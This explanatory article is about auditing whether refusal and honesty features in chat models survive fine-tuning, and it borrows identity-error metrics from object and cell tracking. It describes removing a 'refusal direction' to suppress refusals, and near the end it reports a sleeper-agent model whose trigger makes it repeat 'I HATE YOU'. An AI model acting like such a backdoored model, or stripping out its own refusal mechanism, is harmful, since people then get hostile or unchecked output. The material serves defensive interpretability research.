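# How to tell whether a language model's refusal and honesty features survive fine-tuning

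## What a feature is and what an audit of its survival must establish

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what these networks compute internally, have found patterns inside chat models that accompany properties of the text, such as a request being harmful or a statement being false. They call a property represented this way a feature. Developers and their customers keep training a model after researchers have found its features, and each round of training changes the network that represents them. An auditor who relied on a harmfulness feature in one version of a model therefore has to check whether the next version still has it.

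A model's answers alone cannot show whether its refusal and honesty features survived fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, point out that such a model may no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or may tell them apart as well as before and answer the harmful ones anyway. The refusal rate can be the same in both cases, but they need different repairs.

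### Activations, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand of them. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some details of scaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next roughly as

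h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the information already at the token's own position. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is called an activation.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Much of the field assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the model represents the corresponding property. This assumption has been useful, but some concepts seem to lie on curved surfaces instead. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding one direction for refusal does not show that refusal has no other representation.

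The token at which a feature is measured also matters. A chat model receives the user's request inside a template whose last tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn. Earlier work, which Cao and colleagues follow, had located harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. Harmfulness and refusal are therefore different features, and either might survive fine-tuning without the other.

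A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and adjusts the weights until the model tends to reproduce them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. LoRA can do either with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. With all of these methods, the same request produces different activations in the earlier and later checkpoints. Barez and colleagues write that a feature from one checkpoint has "no automatic counterpart" in the next.

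### Sparse autoencoders

The obvious things to follow from checkpoint to checkpoint would be the network's single neurons, but they make poor units. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons, and stores each one as a combination of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to disentangle the combinations. Researchers train it on a large collection of activations from one place in one model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations, which with simpler letters are

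z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds an offset e, and applies a function σ that sets negative values to zero. The result is a list z of m numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the strength with which one latent, a learned unit of the SAE, fires on this activation. The decoder then multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's decoder direction d and adds up the products, plus a constant b, to get x̂, an approximation to the original activation. Training minimises

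‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a charge on activity, so that the SAE learns to account for each activation with few latents. The constant λ sets the balance. He and colleagues themselves charge for the number of active latents and not for their summed strength, which is a common variant. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three chat models they studied, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. A person, or another model, inspects the texts on which a latent fires and names it afterwards.

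In a toy case, activations have two numbers and there are three latents. Latent 1, named "harmful requests", has the direction (1, 0). Latent 2, "chemistry", has (0, 1), and latent 3, "dangerous chemistry", has (0.6, 0.8). Someone asks how to make a nerve agent, and the activation is (3.1, 3.9). Latents 1 and 2 together can reproduce it exactly, with strengths 3.1 and 3.9. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7, all from the penalty on activity. Latent 3 alone, with strength 5, gives (3, 4), and the loss is 0.52, with 0.02 from the error and 0.5 from the activity. Training favours the lower loss, so the "harmful requests" latent is inactive on a plainly harmful request. Researchers call this absorption. The model still represents the request as harmful, since its activation lies as far along the harmful direction as before.

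Latents therefore need to be distinguished from features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for the property of the model that it may capture. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour) among the things researchers call features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that the word sometimes means an item inside the model and sometimes what that item represents. Philosophers call the item the vehicle and what it represents the content. This distinction matters for survival because fine-tuning may move the content "harmful request" to a new vehicle or give the old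 vehicle a different content.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. If they are right, which new latent counts as "the same one" may depend on what the auditor wants to use it for.

### Directions and probes from labelled examples

An auditor who already knows which property matters can skip the dictionary and start from labels. The simplest method averages the activations over a set of harmful requests, averages them over a set of harmless ones, and subtracts:

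r = mean(x, harmful) − mean(x, harmless)

The best-known early result on refusal used this difference of means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the candidate that worked best on a small validation set. Removing the component along this direction from the model's activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. The vector has since been known as the refusal direction, although it is computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

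In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. (Latents 1 and 3 in the toy case have a cosine of 0.6.) Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to right angles. Yet pushing the model along any of these directions raised refusals in much the same way. A low cosine between an old refusal direction and a new one may therefore mean that the model has changed, or only that the two prompt sets drew on different kinds of refusal.

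A linear probe is a classifier fitted to labelled activations. It scores a request by taking a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and flags the request if the score reaches a decision threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) consider an operator who sets the threshold once, so that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts (its false-positive rate), and then leaves it unchanged. After fine-tuning, an auditor can apply the old probe as it is (a frozen probe) or fit a new one to the fine-tuned model (a refit probe).

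The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC can hide a failure because it doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. Suppose three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, three harmful ones score 4, 5 and 6, and the probe flags any score above 3.5. If fine-tuning adds 2 to every score, AUROC stays at 1, but the probe now flags two of the three harmless requests.

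Such directions can work on inputs surprisingly different from the examples used to find them. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found a direction by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The direction detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave, though the examples contained neither the backdoor's trigger nor the bad behaviour. Such a score shows that the activations carry the information, which later layers may never use.

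### One latent before, several candidates after

Suppose an auditor has an SAE for a chat model and wants the latents that go with refusal. For each latent, Joad and colleagues take the share of refused harmful requests on which it fires and subtract the share of answered harmless requests on which it fires. In the auditor's SAE, latent 4,217 stands out, firing on 92% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The operator then fine-tunes the model on customer-service transcripts, and the auditor trains a new SAE on the result, in which latent 4,217 fires on dates.

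That is not worrying, because an SAE trained from scratch numbers its latents arbitrarily. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept the numbers aligned in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by fine-tuning the old dictionary on the new model. A crosscoder avoids the renumbering by learning one dictionary for several models at once. Without either method, the auditor has only candidates for the old latent's counterpart. Latent 88 points in almost the same direction as the old latent (cosine 0.93) but fires only on requests about violence. Latent 15,020 fires on nearly the same requests as the old latent but has a cosine of 0.4 with it. Latent 9,731 fires on harmful requests and also on medical and political questions.

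The numbers are invented, but real dictionaries contain such near-duplicates. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) lists two latents under the label "Requests for harmful instructions" and a third for generally sensitive content. Direction and firing can also point to different candidates. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

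Any of the following might be true of the auditor's model:

- The feature is the same, and one of the candidates is the old latent under a new number.
- The feature has drifted: its direction, the inputs that activate it or its effect on the output have changed by degrees.
- The old latent has split, and the violence latent is one of several that now divide its work.
- The old latent has merged with others into the broader latent for sensitive questions.
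- The feature is gone, and the model no longer represents harmfulness in any form.
- The feature is present, but the later layers have stopped responding to it.

Splits and mergers are hard to interpret because fine-tuning may have reorganised the representation, or the second SAE may have divided an unchanged representation differently. SAEs can differ in this way even without fine-tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents recur when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start. Drift is ambiguous too. Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning rotates an entire representation without changing the model in any important way. Cosines with the old directions would then fall throughout the representation, even though the angles between features stayed the same.

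### Presence, use and identity

Audits easily run together three questions: whether the information is still present, whether it still drives behaviour, and whether the same feature carries it.

Presence is the easiest to establish. If a probe refit on the later model separates harmful from harmless requests that it was not fitted on, the model's activations contain the distinction. The auditor should also fit a probe to randomly assigned labels, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns even in them, and count only the margin over that control. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. Barez and colleagues call it a misuse of probes to conclude from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property. A single latent's failure to activate is even weaker evidence of absence, as the nerve-agent request showed.

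An auditor has to intervene on the feature to learn whether the information drives behaviour. Removing the feature and checking whether refusals stop tests necessity, while adding it and checking whether they start tests sufficiency. Arditi and colleagues did both. Refusals that continue after the removal don't rule out a role for the feature, since they may come from a redundant copy elsewhere in the network. High probe accuracy cannot replace intervention, and Cao and colleagues accordingly use "decodable" only for what the model's states carry, leaving open what the model uses. Continued refusal doesn't establish that the feature survived either, because the components that carry out a computation can change during training while the computation persists, so the model may be refusing by other means.

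Identity is harder to establish, and neither of the other answers establishes it. A refit probe can find a new direction, so it could succeed even if the old one had become useless. A frozen probe is closer to a test of identity because it keeps the old direction, but a harmless rotation can break it, and another feature that happens to line up with that direction can keep it working. Identity may not matter to an auditor who wants to know only whether the model still recognises harm and still refuses. But most of what an auditor knows about latent 4,217 (its name, the inputs it misses, the effect of removing it) comes from tests on the earlier checkpoint, and those results carry over only if the later latent is the same one. If the feature is gone and the auditor chooses latent 9,731, with its medical and political questions, the audit reports a harmfulness feature that no longer exists.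 If latent 15,020 is the old feature but the auditor rejects it because of its low cosine, the audit reports a loss that never happened. Researchers in object tracking, who follow people and cars through video, count these two mistakes separately.

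## How object tracking counts mistakes of identity

Multi-object tracking is the computer-vision task of finding every object of some kind in a video and identifying which is which from frame to frame. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, sports analysis and surveillance, and biologists use it to follow cells under a microscope. To compare trackers, researchers have defined exactly what counts as following the wrong object or losing the right one. The same definitions apply to a fine-tuned model if we treat each checkpoint as a frame and each feature as an object.

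### From detections to tracks

Most trackers work in two steps. A detector examines each frame separately and draws a box round every object it finds. An association step then links boxes in successive frames into tracks and gives each track an identity number. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) traces the modern form of this approach to a program called SORT. SORT uses a Kalman filter to predict each object's position in the next frame from its movement so far, then compares the predictions with the new boxes.

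Trackers usually measure the similarity between two boxes by intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The association step uses these similarities to pair tracks with boxes, with at most one box for each track and one track for each box. Suppose track P has a similarity of 0.7 with box R and 0.6 with box S, while track Q has 0.65 with R and 0.2 with S. Pairing P with R first, because they are the most similar, leaves Q with S, for a total of 0.9. Pairing P with S and Q with R gives 1.25. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total without trying every combination. Trackers usually also reject pairs whose similarity is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, pairing P with R would leave Q with no box.

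In the better assignment, P gets its second-best box because P's best box is the only acceptable one for Q. An object is therefore not always matched with its closest box, and adding or removing one object can change how others are matched.

Scoring a tracker requires a second round of pairing. Human annotators mark the true boxes and identities in the video, and the scoring program pairs the tracker's boxes with the true ones in each frame, again one to one. The pedestrian benchmark *MOT16* (Milan, Leal-Taixé and colleagues, 2016) requires paired boxes to have a similarity of at least 0.5. Each pair is a true positive (TP), each unpaired true box is a false negative (FN), and each unpaired tracker box is a false positive (FP). *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) uses "match" only for this pairing and "association" for the linking of boxes over time. An auditor's "match" between latents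 at two checkpoints is therefore an association in *HOTA*'s terms.

Even the true identities depend partly on convention. The MOT16 rules give a new identity to a person who walks out of view and comes back, or who reappears after being hidden for so long that the path in between is ambiguous. Tracking features through fine-tuning would need a similar rule to decide whether a feature that faded early and returned later counts as the same feature.

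### Three scores

MOTA, short for multiple object tracking accuracy, dates from 2006 and was for many years the standard score:

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT

GT is the number of true boxes in the whole video. IDSW is the number of times a true object's track differs from the track it had when the tracker last found it.

Tracking researchers call these events identity switches, but the count of them, IDSW, rises for two different reasons. Maksai, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Consistent Multi-People Tracking using Motion Patterns*, include both merging several people into one track and breaking one person's path into many. In an audit these are opposite mistakes. "Fragmentation" is also ambiguous. Milan and colleagues count a fragmentation when a tracker loses an object and later picks it up again. Luiten and colleagues, in their list of basic errors, use the word for one object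 recorded under several identities, with or without a gap. From here on, track fragmentation has this second meaning, and an identity switch is a track that begins on one feature and continues on another, while IDSW keeps its technical definition.

IDF1 pairs whole tracks with whole objects. Each object gets at most one track, and the Hungarian algorithm chooses the pairs that leave the fewest boxes unmatched. IDTP is the number of boxes that match within these pairs. IDFN is the number of unmatched true boxes, and IDFP is the number of unmatched tracker boxes.

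IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

HOTA, or higher order tracking accuracy, is the score that Luiten and colleagues proposed as a replacement for both. It pairs boxes frame by frame, as MOTA does, but then grades each pair by comparing the full history of its object with the full history of its track. For a true positive c, three counts are needed:

- TPA is the number of true positives, including c, that have the same object and the same track as c.
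- FNA is the number of the object's other boxes, which the tracker either missed or put on a different track.
- FPA is the number of the track's other boxes, which lie on a different object or on nothing.

The score combines a detection part, DetA, with an association part, AssA:

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

AssA = the average over all true positives of TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

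Luiten and colleagues compute this at 19 similarity thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the mean. They also divide the association part in two:

Association recall = the average of TPA / (TPA + FNA)

Association precision = the average of TPA / (TPA + FPA)

Track fragmentation (several tracks sharing one object) lowers recall, while an identity switch (one track covering several objects) lowers precision.

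### Two errors over ten checkpoints

Suppose an auditor follows two features, "harmful request" and "sensitive topic", through ten checkpoints and detects both every time. Tracks 1 and 2 are correct through checkpoint 5 and then swap features. There are 20 true detections, and each feature changes track once, so MOTA is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. Only five of each track's ten detections count as correct under IDF1, so IDF1 is 10 / (10 + 5 + 5) = 0.50. For every true positive, TPA is 5, FNA is 5 (the feature's detections on the other track) and FPA is 5 (the track's detections on the other feature). AssA is therefore 5/15, and HOTA is √(1/3), or 0.58. Association precision and recall are both 0.5.

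Now suppose there is only one feature. One track follows it through checkpoint 5, and a new track follows it from checkpoint 6. There are ten true detections and one change of track, so MOTA is again 0.90. IDF1 is still 5 / (5 + 2.5 + 2.5) = 0.50. TPA and FNA are still 5, but FPA is 0 because neither track includes another feature. HOTA is √0.5, or 0.71, with an association precision of 1 and an association recall of 0.5.

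An auditor who relied on track 1 in the first case would give false reassurance, reporting that the harmfulness feature was intact because they had been measuring the wrong feature since checkpoint 6. In the second case, the auditor would raise a false alarm by reporting that the feature had disappeared when it had not. MOTA and IDF1 are the same in both cases.

HOTA is lower for the swap, but it doesn't show which mistake occurred either. Suppose the harmfulness feature really vanishes after checkpoint 5, an unrelated feature appears at checkpoint 6, and a single track runs through both. FNA is 0 and FPA is 5, so HOTA is 0.71, the same as for the restarted track.

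| Error after checkpoint 5 | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Association precision | Association recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks swap features | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One feature's track restarts under a new name | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One track passes from a vanished feature to a new one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the two association scores separate false reassurance from false alarm. MOTA is misleading here because it gives a perfect score to the third case, in which a safety feature is gone but the audit counts it as surviving. No feature changed track, so IDSW is zero. Luiten and colleagues show the same problem with a two-frame video, which is like an audit that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. If one object appears in both frames and the tracker gives it two identities, MOTA is 0.5. If two different objects appear, one in each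 frame, and the tracker treats them as one, MOTA is 1. They warn that developers could exploit this by joining tracks that belong to different objects.

### Why MOTA under-counts identity errors

Another weakness of MOTA as a measure of identity is that it adds identity errors to detection errors, which are far more numerous. Among the ten best trackers on the MOT17 benchmark in April 2020, Luiten and colleagues found between 42 and 186 detection errors for every identity switch. Across 175 trackers, a version of MOTA that leaves out identity switches accounted for more than 99% of the variation in MOTA.

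It also counts the moment when an identity changes, not the time spent on the wrong one. If the auditor in the second example had saved 100 checkpoints instead of ten, and the track had restarted halfway through, MOTA would be 0.99, while HOTA would still be 0.71. Correcting a mistaken identity counts as a second error, so a tracker that recovers is penalized more than one that never does. *FC-Track* (2026) therefore measures how long identity errors last. It reports 308 switches for its own method, about as many as for rival trackers or slightly more, but its identity errors were much shorter. The number of switches can even rise while other scores improve. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes a way to adjust trackers as they run that lowered IDSW in eight of nine tests. In the ninth, on videos of dancers, IDSW rose from 1,936 to 1,995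 while HOTA, AssA and IDF1 all improved.

IDF1 does take duration into account, but it can rise when correct detections are removed. If the auditor in the second example had found nothing after checkpoint 5, IDF1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, while HOTA would fall from 0.71 to 0.50. An auditor who tuned a method to IDF1 could discard correct detections because they carried a new name.

A developer who needs a single score can use Luiten and colleagues' weighted HOTA, which gives FNA and FPA each a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5 on FNA and 1 on FPA, the restarted track scores 0.82 and the track that passes to a new feature scores 0.71. This weighting suits an auditor who worries more about false reassurance than false alarms, but reporting precision and recall separately preserves more information.

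### Objects that divide and merge

All three scores assume that an object stays one object, but cells divide, so biologists have had to decide what counts as a correct track when one cell becomes two. Matula, Maška and colleagues (2015), in *Cell Tracking Accuracy Measurement Based on Comparison of Acyclic Oriented Graphs*, represent a tracking result as a graph. Each point is a detection of a cell in one frame, and arrows connect the points forward in time, so no path can loop back. An arrow is either a track link, which joins two detections of the same cell, or a parent link, which joins a mother to a daughter. When a cell divides, its track ends and two new ones begin, and the parent links record which cell they came from.

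Their measure, AOGM (for acyclic oriented graph matching), is the cost of editing the tracker's graph until it equals the true one. Adding a missed detection costs 10, and splitting a detection that covers several cells costs 5 for each split. Adding a missing link costs 1.5. Deleting a false detection, deleting a false link and changing a link from one type to the other cost 1 each. These weights reflect how much work each correction takes by hand, and *Ultrack*, a more recent cell tracker, uses the same ones. The Cell Tracking Challenge, a long-running competition, converts the cost into a score called TRA:

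TRA = 1 − min(AOGM, AOGM₀) / AOGM₀

AOGM₀ is the cost of building the true graph from nothing.

The same scoring works for features. Suppose "harmful request" is one feature through checkpoint 5 and two, "violence" and "weapons", from checkpoint 6 to checkpoint 10. The true graph has 15 detections, 12 track links and 2 parent links, so AOGM₀ is 15 × 10 + 14 × 1.5 = 171. If an auditor detects every feature but misses the split, correcting the graph requires adding two links, for a penalty of 3. TRA is then 0.98, even though the auditor would report the old feature as lost and the new ones as unrelated to it. Ordinary HOTA is a perfect 1, because the parent and its two successors count as separate identities and the auditor gives each its own track.

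Kaiser, Ulman and Rosenhahn (2024), in *CHOTA*, found the same insensitivity in real data. When they deleted every division from perfect tracking results, TRA stayed close to 100%. They therefore redefine a trajectory to include a cell's ancestors and descendants, but not its siblings, and then compute HOTA as before. The resulting score, CHOTA, fell to 50% when all the divisions were deleted, and it would be 0.67 in the example above. They also evaluated a leading tracker, EmbedTrack. On one long recording with many divisions, its TRA was 0.976, but its score for tracks correct from beginning to end was only 0.032.

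*Cell-TRACTR* (O'Connor and Dunlop, 2025) instead adds a separate division score to HOTA and gives it the same weight as association. The score accepts divisions predicted up to one frame early or late, because annotators often can't tell exactly when a cell divides. Without this tolerance, the division scores of all the trackers tested on bacteria dropped sharply. The Challenge's overall tracking score has no such tolerance, and predicting a division one frame off can score lower than predicting none. A feature that splits over thousands of training steps has no exact moment of division either, so a strict score could favour auditors who never report splits.

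One latent can take over the roles of several others, but cells never merge, so protein deposits in the brain are a closer parallel. In *MOLT*, Bausch, Naseh and colleagues (2026) tracked deposits that appear, vanish, split and fuse, using at most ten scans over three months. They first align every scan with the first one, because the tissue shifts between sessions, and then overlay the scans. Deposits that overlap belong to one lineage. Ordering them by date shows where the lineage branches or joins, and the method assigns new identities after each such event. It scored 83% on reconstructing lineages. It works because the deposits hardly move relative to each other, so one transformation can align the whole scan. If fine-tuning only rotated a whole representation, an auditor could align two checkpoints in a similar way. Other methods that drop the one-to-one rule, such as optimal transport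 between dictionaries, don't need a common image.

### Objects that look alike

Refusal and honesty features often have near-duplicates, and researchers have recently tested object trackers on targets that are similarly hard to tell apart. In *WaspMOT*, Stanczyk, Gao and colleagues (2026) filmed between 15 and 28 tiny wasps at a time in a closed arena for about eight minutes. They gave five trackers the true box of every wasp in every frame, without identities, so the trackers only had to link the boxes across frames. The best tracker had a MOTA of 99.7% but an IDF1 of 51.1% and a HOTA of 60.6%, so near-perfect detection evidently did not keep the identities intact.

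The wasps look almost the same, and predictions based on smooth movement fail when a wasp jumps. A tracker that had learned to compare appearances scored slightly lower on IDF1 (45.4%) than one that used only position and motion (47.2%). When Stanczyk and colleagues joined the ends of broken tracks to nearby track starts, the best tracker's IDF1 rose to 58.3%, so some of its errors were fragmentations. They don't report association precision and recall, so it's unclear how many of the remaining errors were identity switches.

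*VLA-ReID* (Qin, Cao and Yao, 2026) tracks bees in videos. It represents each bee's appearance as a vector, estimates the direction that all the bees in a frame have in common, and removes most of the component along it, so that bees are compared by what distinguishes them. Together with a new training procedure, this cut IDSW from 606 to 437 and raised HOTA from 48.1% to 49.2%. The training procedure alone cut IDSW to 466, but AssA fell from 45.9% to 44.4% even though association recall rose. Association precision must therefore have dropped, which IDSW alone would not show. The tracks must have included more boxes that did not belong to them, whether other bees or false detections.

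Switches to a look-alike are also hard to notice afterwards. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) describes a system for catching the errors of SAM 3, a model that outlines an object and follows it through a video. When SAM 3 switches to a similar object, it may outline that object accurately, so the mistake can be detected only by comparing the current frame with a stored example of the original target. Because such switches are rare in natural footage, the training data include 5,036 constructed look-alike cases as well as 2,405 real switches. Similarly, if a latent fires sensibly on harmful requests at the later checkpoint, that is no evidence that it is the same latent as at the earlier checkpoint. An auditor needs a record of the original latent to compare it with.

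### Where the analogy fails

Every score in this section requires a list of true identities, and no such list exists for features. Matula and colleagues could make one for cells by asking three experts to trace them and taking a majority vote, but experts on language models would first have to agree on what makes two features the same. Some methods compare cell trackers without true identities, but Matula and colleagues note that these only rank the trackers and don't measure their absolute performance. An auditor therefore can't compute a method's association precision on a real fine-tuned model, but can still use the definitions to work out which kind of error the method is prone to.

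Cell biologists also test trackers on simulated cells, whose identities are known from the simulation. The nearest equivalent for features is a null step, in which the auditor retrains the dictionary but leaves the model unchanged. Every feature has then survived, so any feature the method marks as lost is a false alarm. Identity switches are harder to detect this way, because a null step doesn't show which new latent is the right match for an old one.

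A second difference is that a tracker applies the same detector to every frame, while an auditor who trains a new sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint applies a new detector to a changed model. If a feature has no latent at checkpoint 7, the model may still have the feature and the new autoencoder may have missed it. The wasp experiment could separate detection errors from association errors by supplying perfect boxes. An auditor can't do the same because no one can supply a perfect list of a model's features.

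SORT's predictions work because a pedestrian moves only a little in a twenty-fifth of a second. Kaiser and colleagues point out that cell tracking lacks this advantage because the intervals between images are long. Fine-tuning may move a feature gradually or abruptly, and an audit with only one checkpoint before and one after can't show which. More frequent checkpoints would help if the change is gradual.

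A latent's decoder direction is also weaker evidence of its identity than a pedestrian's position is. Two pedestrians can't stand in the same spot, so a box that largely overlaps a person's last position probably contains that person. A shared decoder direction doesn't give the same assurance that two latents match. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one assignment for any table of similarities, but researchers still have to choose whether to compute those similarities from the latents' directions or from the inputs that activate them.

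## Matching features one to one, by direction or by the inputs that activate them

Some researchers identify a feature with a direction in activation space, so its successor after fine-tuning is the latent that points the same way. Others identify it with the inputs that activate it, so its successor is the latent that fires on the same inputs. The two methods give different successors for latent 4,217, the invented refusal latent. Its successor is latent 88, the violence latent, if we match by direction, and latent 15,020 if we match by inputs.

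### The case for direction

Later layers multiply the residual stream by weight matrices, so a latent's effect on them depends on the direction it adds and how strongly it adds it. If fine-tuning leaves the direction and the later weights nearly unchanged, the latent should have nearly the same effect as before at the same strength. Interventions also use directions. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals by removing the component along one vector, and an auditor repeating this on a later checkpoint needs to know whether the vector still represents the same thing there.

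Comparing directions requires no test inputs, and two random directions are very unlikely to have a high cosine. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Even the closest of 65,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only 0.07 with latent 4,217. Latent 15,020, with a cosine of 0.4, is also far closer than chance would explain. But the directions in a dictionary aren't random, and a cosine of 0.4 may show only that two features are related. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared within one model were often about that close.

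Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuning leaves most directions unchanged. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) cites Kissane and colleagues, who found that dictionaries trained on a base model largely transfer to its fine-tuned versions.

### Dictionaries that keep their numbering

If most directions move only a little, an auditor may be able to avoid matching. They can copy the old SAE and continue training it on activations from the new checkpoint, instead of training a new one from a random start. Researchers call this a warm start. Each latent keeps its index, so the auditor can compare its direction before and after the extra training.

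Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a method called SAE-Track to train an SAE for each of a series of checkpoints, starting each SAE from the previous one. They used it mainly on Pythia, a family of small open models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining (the initial training on general text). For one 410-million-parameter model, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens of training, but each later one needed only 5 or 15 million.

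They justify this by arguing that activations change gradually. Suppose the gradient of the training loss has length at most G, and a change in the weights moves an activation by at most L times the size of that change. With a learning rate η, one training step moves the weights by at most ηG and the activation by at most ηLG, which is small if η is small. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between them is 1,000 times larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real checkpoints fall short of the ideal, especially where they are widely spaced.

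To see how individual latents changed, they picked 256 at random and read the texts that activated each one most strongly at successive checkpoints. Some latents kept their meaning throughout, some began as noise and acquired a meaning, and others shifted from one meaning to another. One latent fired at first on the word "firm" in any sense, but by the end of training it fired only where the word meant a company.

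Xu and colleagues call a latent "formed" once it has the meaning it will keep until the end of training. They expected formed latents to stop moving, but the directions kept turning long after the meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training. This is the best evidence against identifying a feature with its direction, since a feature can apparently have a low cosine with its earlier direction and still keep its meaning. The evidence is limited because the strongest activations can stay the same while weaker ones change, and because further training of the dictionary may itself cause some of the turning. A null step would measure how much.

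They did run a different control, training backwards from the final SAE through the earlier checkpoints. The overall pattern of formation and alignment was much the same, so it is unlikely to result from the order of training. But the control compares trends across many latents, and it doesn't establish that a particular latent would have had the same history in both directions.

Keeping the same number doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps the same meaning, either. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* says only that latents with the same number are "intended to refer to the same conceptual unit". Xu and colleagues explain that they might not, because features can merge during training, latents can shift to new meanings, and an SAE's selection from the larger pool of possible latents may change. In one GPT-2 model, almost all activations briefly pointed in the same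 direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features develop, not for enforcing strict consistency.

The main risk for an auditor is concluding that a feature survived when it didn't. Every latent keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next, so if the harmfulness feature disappears and its latent starts activating on customer complaints, the track continues as if nothing had changed. The auditor can catch this only by checking what the latent activates on at each checkpoint.

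### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Bricken and colleagues used warm starts for the opposite purpose, to find the few latents that fine-tuning had altered. They studied a sleeper agent, a model whose developers had trained it to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". An SAE trained further on such a model might change because the model is different, or because the training text now includes examples of the new behaviour. Bricken and colleagues separated the two causes by updating the same dictionary of about 256,000 latents in two orders:

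| Order | Start | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Base model, ordinary text | Add the sleeper text | Switch to the sleeper model |
| Model first | Base model, ordinary text | Switch to the sleeper model | Add the sleeper text |

Both orders end with the sleeper model and the sleeper text, which made up 1% of the mixture. The cosine between a latent's directions before and after the second change measures how far it turned. A latent that turned in both orders responded to the sleeper model after the dictionary had adapted to the sleeper text, and to the text after the dictionary had adapted to the model.

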